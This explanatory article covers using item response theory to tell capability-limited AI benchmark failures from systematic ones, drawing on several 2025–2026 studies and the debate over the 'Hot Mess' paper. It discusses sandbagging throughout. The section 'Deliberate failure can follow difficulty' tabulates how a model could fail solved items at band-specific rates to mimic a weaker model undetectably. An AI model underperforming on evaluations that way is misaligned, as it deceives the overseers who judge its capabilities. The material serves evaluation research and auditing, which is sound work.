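# Using item difficulty to tell ordinary AI failures from systematic ones

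## How item response theory predicts where a model will fail

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the probability that a particular test-taker will answer each question on a test correctly. Psychometricians developed it for testing people. AI researchers now apply it to language models, treating the language model as the test-taker and each question or task in a benchmark as an item with a right or wrong result. The predicted probabilities provide a baseline for interpreting failures. A language model that fails only because its ability is limited should fail mostly on hard items and rarely on easy ones. If its failures follow a different pattern, something besides difficulty may be the cause, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on an evaluation) or simply a habit of answering "Yes".

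A benchmark score counts a model's correct answers but doesn't show which items it got wrong. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy Llama-3-70B and Smaug Llama-3-70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven items, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better at logical deduction involving three objects. Another pair, a Phi model and a DeepSeek model, answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly. Exactly one of these two was right on 2,158 items, which means that Phi solved 1,086 items that DeepSeek missed and DeepSeek solved 1,072 that Phi missed.

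To see where the failures fall, an evaluator has to go back to the table from which the score came. Each row is a model, each column an item, and each cell holds a 1 for a correct response or a 0 for a failure. A small invented example:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
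| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Models correct | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |

Models B and E both score 3. Model B fails on the two items that the fewest models solve, as a model of middling strength would. Model E solves those two but fails on item 1, which every other model gets right. Results like Model E's raise the question posed by Martínez-Plumed and Castellano (2022) in *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*: did the system fail because the instance was hard, or because of something else? A reader can compare five items by eye, but comparing thousands, with a good deal of chance in the responses, requires probabilities.

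Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, and Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the US Educational Testing Service, independently worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, and testing bodies now rely on it for examinations such as the GRE and the TOEFL. Two papers brought it into machine learning in 2016. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues treated 128 classifiers as the test-takers and individual data points as the items. In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu used answers from nearly 1,000 people on each of 180 sentence pairs to build a scale for language-processing systems, to their knowledge the first use of the theory in that field. With large language models, the main attraction became shorter tests, since an item that every model passes or every model fails can be removed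 without losing information. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), earlier projects had already cut capability benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their items while preserving the ranking of models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted the theory to eight safety benchmarks and also audited single models using person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a whole response pattern is.

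### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version is the Rasch model, or one-parameter model. It gives each language model one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b:

P = σ(θ − b)

P, the probability of a correct response, equals σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. That chance rises to 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The unit is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so even a strong model has some chance of failing an easy item.

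The Rasch model requires all items to respond to ability equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops this requirement by adding a discrimination a for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, θ − b, by the item's discrimination, a, before converting it to a probability. When discrimination is high, the chance of success climbs steeply around b, so models slightly below that point mostly fail and models slightly above it mostly pass. When discrimination is low, the curve is shallow, so weak models sometimes pass and strong ones sometimes fail. Difficulty is still the ability at which the chance of success is 50%, but a given model is no longer always more likely to fail the item with the higher b. For example, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item with b = −1 and a = 0.5, but an 88% chance on a harder item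 with b = 0 and a = 2. Whether a failure is surprising therefore depends on the predicted probability of success, and judging by difficulty alone can mislead.

Luo and colleagues note that, in the two-parameter model, a language model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. The formula cannot represent one language model being better at adjectives and another at deduction, so any such specialisation shows up as a departure from the prediction.

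Multiple-choice items need one more term, because a model that knows nothing will still be right some of the time. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The chance of success now starts at c for the weakest models and rises toward 1 as ability grows. With four equally plausible options, c is about 0.25. At θ = b the probability is 0.625, halfway between c and 1, so b no longer marks an even chance. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses a ceiling d, the highest probability that even very capable models reach on an item. A ceiling below 1 accounts for items that strong models fail at a steady rate.

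Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether the extra parameters improve the fit by comparing all four versions on each of their eight benchmarks, counting the safe or truthful response as correct. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight, and the fitted discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. The guessing floor improved the fit on only one benchmark by the Akaike criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. The researchers suspect that lenient grading there acted like a floor. However, the simpler Rasch model scored better on seven of the eight by the Bayesian criterion, which penalises parameters more heavily. The group kept the two-parameter model, arguing that the spread in discriminations was too large to ignore. That seems the safer choice for judging failures, because even ordinary models fail easy-looking items that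 have shallow curves.

### Estimating abilities and items together

The evaluator observes only the table of ones and zeros, and must estimate the models' abilities (θ) and the items' properties (a and b) from it at the same time. The usual method is maximum likelihood. For any proposed values of θ, a and b, the formula gives a probability for each cell, which is P if the model succeeded and 1 − P if it failed. Multiplying these over the whole table gives the probability of the observed responses, and the estimates are the values that maximize it.

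Estimating an item's difficulty seems to require knowing the models' abilities, which must themselves be estimated from the items the models solve. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe a solution that goes back to the statistician Allan Birnbaum. It starts with rough abilities, such as the number of items each model got right, and uses them to estimate the item parameters. It then holds the item parameters fixed and re-estimates the abilities, repeating both steps until the two sets of estimates agree. Lalor, Wu and Yu used marginal maximum likelihood, which is more common today. This method averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while fitting the items, and only afterwards places each test-taker on the scale.

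Small cohorts make the fitting unstable. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and more than 5,000 items. If every stronger model passes an item and every weaker one fails it, the likelihood keeps improving as the curve approaches a vertical step, and the estimate of a grows without limit. The group added priors, assumptions that pull extreme values back towards plausible ones, and tested them by fitting two halves of the cohort separately. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half without priors. With priors they kept 68%, so about a third of the apparent discrimination still came from which models were in the sample.

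Ability and difficulty estimates have no natural zero. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b, and therefore every probability, unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. Software sets the zero by convention. Dexterities' *comparing parameter estimates from dexter* (2018), a post about a package for test analysis, describes setting the first item's difficulty to zero during estimation and the average difficulty to zero for reporting. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations leaves every probability the same.

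Another convention sets zero at the average ability of the calibration cohort, the test-takers whose responses determined the item parameters. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above that cohort's average. The same accuracy can therefore correspond to very different abilities, depending on the items and on who else took them. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, reproduces an example from the 2016 experiment. A system's accuracy of 96.5% on an easier set of sentence pairs placed it at the 45th percentile of the human respondents, while its accuracy of 78.9% on a harder set placed it at the 96th.

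Multiplying probabilities across the table is valid only under an assumption that psychometricians call local independence. As Lalor, Wu and Yu state it, responses to different items are independent of each other for a given level of ability. Items are still correlated across the cohort, because strong models tend to pass both of any two items and weak models tend to fail both. The assumption is that ability accounts for all of that correlation, so once θ is known, knowing that a model failed item 7 does not help predict its result on item 8.

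Some items break this condition. If five questions refer to one passage and a model misreads the passage, it fails all five. Luo and colleagues found a more extreme case in a BBH task with yes-or-no answers. The model BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer was "No". For that model, one failure on a "No" item was enough to predict the other 127, whatever their difficulty.

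### A worked example with 100 items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in five bands of 20, with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Every item has a discrimination of 1 and no guessing floor, and the model under test has an ability of 1. The gap between ability and difficulty determines the chance of success in each band, and the expected number of failures is 20 times the chance of failure. The last column shows the standard deviation, which is how much the actual count typically differs from the expected number by chance.

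| Difficulty b | Gap θ − b | Probability of success | Expected failures out of 20 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.881 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 14.6 | 2.0 |

This column of failures is the simplest form of the expected failure pattern. It totals about 33 failures, or a score of 67.

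Even a model that is doing its best is likely to fail some easy items. In the easiest band, it has a 62% chance of at least one failure and a 24% chance of two or more. Its chance of passing all 40 items in the two easiest bands is only about 3%. An auditor who treated any failure on an easy item as a warning sign would therefore flag nearly every honest model of this ability. Four or more failures in the easiest band are a more reasonable warning sign, because an honest model has only about a 1.3% chance of failing that many.

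Suppose a second model also scores 67 but spreads its 33 failures evenly, six or seven to a band. The Rasch model estimates ability from the total score alone, so the second model gets the same θ of about 1 as the first. But at that ability, the probability of six or more failures in the easiest band is about 1 in 4,000. The second model offset those failures by solving more of the hardest items than expected.

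These small probabilities are reliable only if the item parameters and assumptions behind them are sound. If the easiest items had a discrimination of 0.5 instead of 1, the expected number of failures among them would be 3.6, and four would be ordinary. With a discrimination of 2, the expected number would be 0.05, and even one failure would be worth investigating. The assumption of local independence matters just as much. If the 20 easiest items were five groups of four near-copies, and the model passed or failed each group as a whole, the expected number of failures would stay at 0.9, but the chance of four or more would rise from 1.3% to about 22%, because failing any one group would produce four failures at once.

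In the same example, two models that both have an ability of exactly 1, and whose responses are independent, would still differ on about 32 of the 100 items, mostly in the middle and upper bands, where the outcome is close to a coin toss. Phi and DeepSeek disagree on 2,158 items, or 37% of the total, so the number of disagreements alone proves little. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked at 41 pairs of models whose abilities a 40-item test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, roughly a fifth of the full set. Where the disagreements fall can be more informative than how many there are.

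Real responses follow the theory only approximately. Zhou and colleagues fitted the version with both a floor and a ceiling to 12 language models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, then tested it on held-out responses. Four conventional fitting methods predicted between 71% and 72% of these responses correctly, and a neural network that estimated the same parameters reached 80%. Some errors are unavoidable because the theory gives only probabilities. In the five-band example, someone who knew the true ability and every difficulty, and always predicted the more likely outcome, would be right only 76% of the time. Twelve models also provide very little data for estimating four parameters per item.

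Luo and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to chance. In a subset of 100 models, they began with a prediction that already allowed each model its own strengths by task and by correct answer. Adding a term for further affinities between particular models and particular items improved predictions of held-back responses in all ten of the overlapping splits they tried. Ordinary models from a public leaderboard therefore have stable strengths and weaknesses that a single ability score cannot represent. Some of their failures are systematic, meaning that a lasting feature of the model or the item helps predict them even after accounting for difficulty, though the model need not be following a strategy.

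## What "noise-like" failure means and what the inference assumes

Evaluators often call failures that come from limited ability "noise", but they use the word for two separate questions. One is whether the model would fail the same item again on a rerun, and the other is whether the item's difficulty predicts the failure. Reruns can differ because a language model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Difficulty can predict a failure that recurs on every run, and it may have nothing to do with one that disappears on the next run.

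| | Difficulty predicts the failure | Difficulty does not predict the failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The failure recurs** | A small model fails an olympiad problem on all five runs because it lacks the mathematics | A model that handles most school arithmetic keeps getting two-sevenths of 84 wrong |
| **The failure comes and goes** | A model solves a problem close to its own ability on three runs out of five | A sound program for an easy problem exceeds the time limit once, because the grading server was slow |

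The two-sevenths error comes from *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school maths problems. When two-sevenths of 84 golf balls were blue, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model counted 12 blue balls instead of 24, and it made this kind of error repeatedly. The time-limit example is based on a warning in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which submitted model-written programs to the coding site LeetCode. A verdict of "time limit exceeded" depends partly on the site's own timing, so identical code can pass on one submission and fail on another.

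Item response theory distinguishes the columns of the table, and reruns distinguish the rows. An auditor who looked only at recurrence would be suspicious of the small model's olympiad failure, even though that failure is ordinary.

### Why one response per item is not enough

Suppose the expected failure pattern gives a model a 50% chance of failing each of 20 equally difficult items. A "coin-tossing" model has that chance on every item each time it runs. A "fixed" model always fails some of the items and always passes the rest, and each item is equally likely to be in either group. In a single run, both models fail about ten items. No calculation on that run can tell them apart, because each item has an independent 50% chance of being a failure in either case. On a second run, the coin-tossing model repeats its earlier result on about ten items, while the fixed model repeats it on all 20.

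The same thing holds for any success rate. Let p be the model's chance of success on a given item in a fresh run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues divide the variance of a single response into two parts:

total variance = variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p) over items

When every result is 0 or 1, the total variance equals m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. One run of each item is enough to estimate m, and therefore the total variance, but not how much of that variance is due to chance. Estimating the part due to chance takes a second run. Two runs of an item with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates that part.

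The group gave 16 models 99 LeetCode problems, using two prompts and five runs each. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 79.7% of the problems, so most failures recurred. Two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the split. The temperature was 0.3, lower than many evaluations use, and the problems tended to be either easy or hard for a given model. Both factors make results more repeatable. The variance between problems also includes ordinary differences in difficulty. Reruns can therefore show that a failure is consistent, but the evaluator still needs the item's difficulty to judge whether it is surprising.

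A handful of reruns can also mislead. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt that produces no failures in a few samples may still have a real chance of failure. An item that fails 10% of the time will pass five runs in a row 59% of the time, and an item that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five in a row about 17% of the time.

Reruns are also not a substitute for more items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model at temperature 0 whose reruns all give the same result. An evaluator who counted each rerun as a new observation could make any difference look as significant as they liked by adding reruns. Suppose a model fails four of the 20 easiest items in the earlier five-band example. If the evaluator runs all 20 items five times and the same four fail each time, the tally becomes 20 failures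 out of 100, but the evidence of misfit is still four items out of 20.

A rerun also has to start afresh. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that an unsupported claim in a long answer made the next claim more likely to be unsupported. In responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the increase ranged from 8% to 71% across the Qwen3 models tested and grew with model size. A chance error early in a response can therefore lead to repeated errors in the rest of it, which disappear when the model starts again. An evaluator who scores several items from one response would see a cluster of failures with a single accidental cause.

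Holland (1990) distinguishes two interpretations of the probability P in item response theory. On the "stochastic subject" reading, a 95% chance of success means that the individual test-taker would succeed on 95% of fresh attempts. On the random-sampling reading, it means that 95% of test-takers with that ability get the item right. If a model fails such an item five times in a row, the chance of this is about 1 in 3 million on the stochastic-subject reading. On the random-sampling reading, it may be 1 in 20, because the model could be one of the 5% that always fail the item.

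Psychometricians could seldom test which reading was right, because people remember the question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) observes that a language model can answer the same question again without remembering its earlier attempt. The high recurrence on LeetCode suggests that evaluators should not treat P as a rerun probability without checking. A calibration cohort with one response per model and item supports only the population reading.

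### The Hot Mess study

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used reruns to ask how advanced AI systems will fail: by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by behaving inconsistently. They divided a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the spread of its individual answers around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by retraining a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied the random draws and, on two benchmarks, the worked examples in the prompt. They defined error-incoherence as variance's share of total error, summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of the error comes from variance.

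When results are marked only right or wrong, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a success on a rerun. With squared error, an item with success probability p has an average error of 1 − p, which divides into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the share of the total error across items that is due to variance. If a model always fails one item and fails another half the time, two-thirds of its failures come from the first item and never reverse on a rerun. The other third reverse half the time, so the error-incoherence is one-sixth. The measure concerns the rows of the four-way table and does not use item difficulty.

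The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by the summer of 2025. Their benchmarks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples and sampled three responses with each. They measured error on multiple-choice questions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ, so scattering among several wrong options also counts as variance. Two other versions of the decomposition gave similar results.

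Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on every benchmark and for every frontier model they measured. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so they also split the responses to each question at that question's median length. The longer responses had higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Raising the reasoning budget in the model's settings had a much smaller effect, and for most models it reduced error-incoherence.

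Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of model size depended on question difficulty. They grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest group, although the researchers describe the trend on the hardest group as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate with size in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the remaining error. Chakrabarti reports a similar trend using a different measure, the gap between a model's word probabilities and those of a stronger model. Variance's share of squared error rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. But this variance is a spread across possible next words, so it only loosely supports claims about how whole answers vary between reruns.

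The result for reasoning length is more useful for judging failures on easy items. If harder items had a lower p on each run, failures on them would be less likely to reverse, and error-incoherence would fall as items got harder. On SWE-bench, where the right-or-wrong calculation applies to each software test, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions a task took. If tasks that need more actions are also harder, failures on easy items tend to recur, even when there is no reason to suspect a strategy.

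### What "bias" does and does not mean

Hägele and colleagues link bias to misalignment, the pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, and variance to industrial accidents. Yet ignorance of the same fact can produce either, without any unintended goal. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may choose the same wrong option in all 30 samples, so its error is all bias. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess evenly among four options. Under the Brier score, one of the alternative error measures the researchers tried, half of that model's error is bias and half is variance. A wrong answer key would also make a consistently correct model appear biased, but the researchers assumed that the labels contained no errors.

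In an experiment where small models learned to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The forum user RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this was no evidence about misaligned aims, because the smaller models' bias came from a lack of ability. He also thought the paper gave too much weight to the cases in which larger models were less consistent. Among the Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A co-author of the paper accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

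Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, apologised for sloppy wording in the paper's blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He questioned the contrast between ability and propensity, arguing that a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. He also pointed to a clear positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence in two of the three settings: the imitation experiment and a survey in which people ranked AI systems, animals and organisations by their own impressions. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relation with intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the link with longer tasks as the most robust finding.

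*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning correlates with more varied answers but argues that this may not show anything about the models. For many questions, a short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two options, while a longer chain could justify more. The spread of answers would then reflect the questions, and comparing short and long responses to the same question would not remove the effect.

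On the narrower dispute about bias, RobertM has the stronger argument. A model can be biased without pursuing any goal, even if Sohl-Dickstein is right that a model secretly pursuing its own goals would show up as biased because it would reliably produce an outcome its developers did not want.

### The inference, premise by premise

With recurrence and difficulty separated, the reasoning behind the whole method can be written out:

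1. Failures due only to limited ability follow difficulty.
2. These failures do not follow difficulty.
3. So something besides ability and difficulty is at work.

The logic is valid, but "follow" has a statistical meaning here. Failures follow difficulty if they occur about as often in each band as in the expected failure pattern. Statement 2 means that a departure as large as the observed one would be very improbable, so the conclusion is also probabilistic.

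The inference also depends on what "limited ability" means. If it means only a low θ, premise 1 is true by definition, because the theory derives every failure probability from θ and the item's parameters. The conclusion is then only that one number does not fully describe this model, which Luo and colleagues found to be true of ordinary models too. In everyday use, however, a model has limited ability if there are things it does not know or cannot do. Premise 1 is then a claim about how real models fail, and it can be wrong.

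Some evidence supports this assumption. Wang compared pairs of models question by question, which cancels much of the difficulty they share. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, lasting differences between questions typically contributed less than half as much uncertainty as reruns did. So once shared difficulty is removed, most of the remaining disagreement between two models is chance. But this result is an average over the whole benchmark, and a few fixed failures on easy items would hardly change it.

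Kim and colleagues found failures of that sort in models that showed no sign of trying to fail. Their variants differed only in names and numbers, and the models failed very few of them, but in some problems a single value accounted for most of the failures. The fraction 2/7 appeared in 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on the juggling problem. The number 35 appeared in 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures on another problem, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. Variants with one part water accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures on a recipe problem. In those variants, the model tended to add an irrelevant conversion from cups to teaspoons.

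It is unclear how general this is. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority of many responses was wrong, which removes most accidental slips and leaves the recurring errors. They also left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse. For the 17 combinations they kept, they measured how unevenly failures were spread over the values of each name or number, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The score for the most uneven name or number in each combination ranged from 0.21 to 0.98. Failures were often strongly concentrated, but not always.

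Small changes in wording cause similar trouble. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the requested word count in 48 writing tasks. Changing the limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model Qwen3-8B fail many tasks it had passed, although the looser limit is, if anything, easier to meet. Unless each prompt is run several times, some of those changes could be due to chance.

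The same group built a benchmark of 541 cases with ten closely related prompts each, and credited a model with a case only if it passed all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but about 78% on this stricter measure. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have passed all ten in only 66% of cases. Its failures were instead clustered in particular cases, which could be because it had stable weaknesses or because some cases were harder.

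Premise 1 is therefore best treated as a tendency. It predicts most of a model's results but fails on small sets of items that vary by model and that difficulty alone doesn't predict. Wrong answer keys and benchmarks that test several abilities create further exceptions. An auditor can still use the inference if they compare a model's departures from the tendency with those of ordinary models.

### Systematic does not mean strategic

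Even when both premises hold, they establish only that the failures are systematic, meaning that something stable besides difficulty helps predict them. A failure is strategic if the model fails because failing serves an aim, whether from its training or from an instruction in the prompt. Strategic failures are often systematic, but a failure can easily be systematic without being strategic, as the examples in this section show.

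Suppose two models of equal ability get identical results on a test, and both fail the same 15 easy chemistry items. One never saw the relevant material in training. The other is sandbagging to hide its knowledge of chemistry. Any statistic an auditor calculates from these results will be the same for both models. Reruns may not help, because both models can fail the same items every time. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence beyond these results, such as correct answers from the second model when it has no reason to hide what it knows.

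### Deliberate failure can follow difficulty

The inference does not work in reverse. If failures follow difficulty, it does not follow that limited ability is their only cause, because a model could choose its failures to match the pattern. Take the earlier benchmark of 100 items in five bands, and a model whose true ability is 1 but which wants to look like a model with an ability of 0. It solves whatever it can, then deliberately gives wrong answers to some of the items it has solved, at a rate that depends on the band:

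| Difficulty b | Chance of success at θ = 1 | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Share of solved items to fail deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 8% |
| −1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 17% |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 56% |

The expected score falls from 67 to 50. If the model decides each item separately, its results have exactly the same distribution as an honest model's with an ability of 0, so no test on a single run can detect the deception, however many items the benchmark has. The model would need to estimate both its own ability and the difficulty of each item fairly well. The sandbagging experiments address whether real models can do this. A cruder strategy, such as failing every item above a certain difficulty, would leave an unnaturally sharp cutoff.

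Reruns might expose a model that randomly chooses which items to fail on each run. It would fail different LeetCode problems each time, whereas a weaker model would mostly fail the same ones. But the model could avoid this by using some detail of each item's wording to decide whether to fail it, so that it fails the same items on every run. Inconsistent failures also wouldn't rule out deliberate behaviour. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, so an expert player's moves vary between games and would count as incoherent under a variance-based measure.

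## Where difficulty estimates come from and what they hide

The calculations so far have taken each item's difficulty as given, but an evaluator has to estimate it, usually from one of four sources: other models' responses, human success rates or ratings, the time a skilled person needs, or a rubric for rating the item's demands. The same failure can look ordinary on a scale built from one source and very surprising on a scale built from another.

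| Source of difficulty | An item is easy if | What a failure on an easy item means |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' responses | Most models in the calibration cohort pass it | The model fails where its peers succeed |
| Human success rates or ratings | Most people pass it or judge it easy | The model fails where people succeed, though other models may fail there too |
| Human working time | A skilled person finishes it quickly | The model fails a task that is short for an expert |
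| Rubrics | It demands little of every ability on the list | The model fails although it seems to have the abilities the item needs |

### Other models' responses

Luo et al., Fonseca Rivera et al., and Zhou et al. all estimated difficulty from language models' responses. These data are easy to collect, and they measure what is hard for models rather than for people. But the method can be circular, because the failures an auditor wants to explain may be among the responses used to estimate difficulty.

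Suppose a calibration cohort has 100 models, all with an ability of 0, and 95 of them share a flaw from training that makes them fail an arithmetic question almost any adult can answer.

1. The 95 flawed models fail, so the item's column in the response table holds 95 zeros and 5 ones.
2. The fit uses nothing but these responses. Under the Rasch model, an item that 95% of this cohort fails gets a difficulty of about 2.9.
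3. An auditor tests a new model that has an ability of 1 and the same flaw. Its predicted chance of failing the item is 87%.
4. The model fails, as predicted, so the failure adds almost nothing to any measure of misfit.

If the auditor had taken the difficulty from people's results instead, and it came to −2 on the same scale, the predicted chance of failure would be under 5%. The flaw would then be worth investigating. With model-derived difficulty, its visibility depends on how many models in the cohort share it:

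| Share of the cohort that fails | Estimated difficulty | Chance that a model with θ = 1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.9 | 2% |
| 25% | −1.1 | 11% |
| 50% | 0 | 27% |
| 95% | 2.9 | 87% |

A flaw stands out only if it is rare in the cohort. If all 100 models fail an item, its best-fitting difficulty is infinite, and only a prior keeps the estimate finite.

The method can even flag the wrong model. A model with an ability of 1 and no flaw has a predicted 13% chance of passing the item that 95% of the cohort fails. Its predicted chance of passing ten such items is about one in a billion, so if it does pass them all, it shows heavy misfit, while the flawed models show none.

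Shared training data can cause the opposite error. If most of the cohort saw an item's answer during training, the item looks easy, and a model that never saw the answer may fail it for an ordinary reason. Zhou and colleagues found many items with unusually high guessing floors and took them as a possible sign of this contamination.

Adding parameters does not remove the circularity. When strong models keep failing an item, the fit can lower the item's ceiling instead of raising its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found low ceilings in two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, and attributed them to vague or underspecified questions. A blind spot shared by all the strong models would produce the same low ceiling. Their cohort had only 12 models, so a few shared failures could be enough to lower an item's ceiling.

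Models share failures that an independent measure of difficulty does not explain. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, gave eight models sets of invented grammar rules and asked whether the rules could generate a given string of symbols. More rules and longer strings make this problem harder in a mathematically precise sense, so the researchers could set the difficulty in advance. Accuracy fell to near chance as either increased. Yet among grammars of similar size and strings of similar length, most models still did worse on the same ones.

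GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini tended to agree with each other but disagree with the other models. Petty and colleagues think this is probably because these two leaned towards accepting strings, unlike the others. A bias towards one answer can therefore be mistaken for difficulty. If most of a cohort leans towards "No", items whose correct answer is "Yes" will look hard.

### Human success rates and ratings

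Human results come from outside the cohort, so a failure that every model shares remains visible. But different items are often hard for people and for models, and most of those differences are harmless.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared difficulty for models with difficulty for students on four sets of exam questions that real students had tried: 667 from the US medical licensing exam, 793 Cambridge English reading questions, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. The study had 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, answer the questions, and fitted the Rasch model to the results to rank the questions by difficulty. It compared this ranking with the students' using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.13 for the medical questions,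 0.39 for SAT maths and about 0.3 for the other two sets.

This agreement is weak partly because the tests were too easy for the models. On 76% of the medical questions, at least 90% of the 21 models answered correctly, so each of those questions has a total of 19, 20 or 21 correct answers. Rasch difficulty depends only on that total, so these questions have at most three difficulty values among them. A ranking with so many ties cannot match another ranking closely.

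Still, student difficulty was a poor predictor of how models did on the medical questions. Over 90% of the models solved 70% of the third that students found hardest, close to the 76% they solved in the whole set. The gap was larger in SAT maths, where they solved 32% of the hardest third and 55% overall. An auditor who used student difficulty for the medical exam would predict failures on the wrong questions for nearly every model, and honest models would routinely show misfit.

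The opposite mismatch, where students find a question easy and most models fail it, was rare. It occurred in 0% to 1.3% of the easiest third of each set, or about six questions for SAT maths.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the player uses them to list as many words as possible, all containing one particular letter. Tuck and Verma had success rates from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle and tested 39 configurations of Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini models. Treating each word in each puzzle as an item, they found correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 between human difficulty and the models' misses.

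The models almost always missed some words that people found easily. On average, 91% of people found "data", but the configurations missed it 94% of the time. For "illicit", the figures were 84% and 98%. Thirty of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, which were the weakest, but that does not explain the result. Even if all the successes came from the nine Claude and GPT configurations, those nine would still have missed "data" at least 73% of the time. Tuck and Verma hypothesize that the models rely too much on how common letter sequences are.

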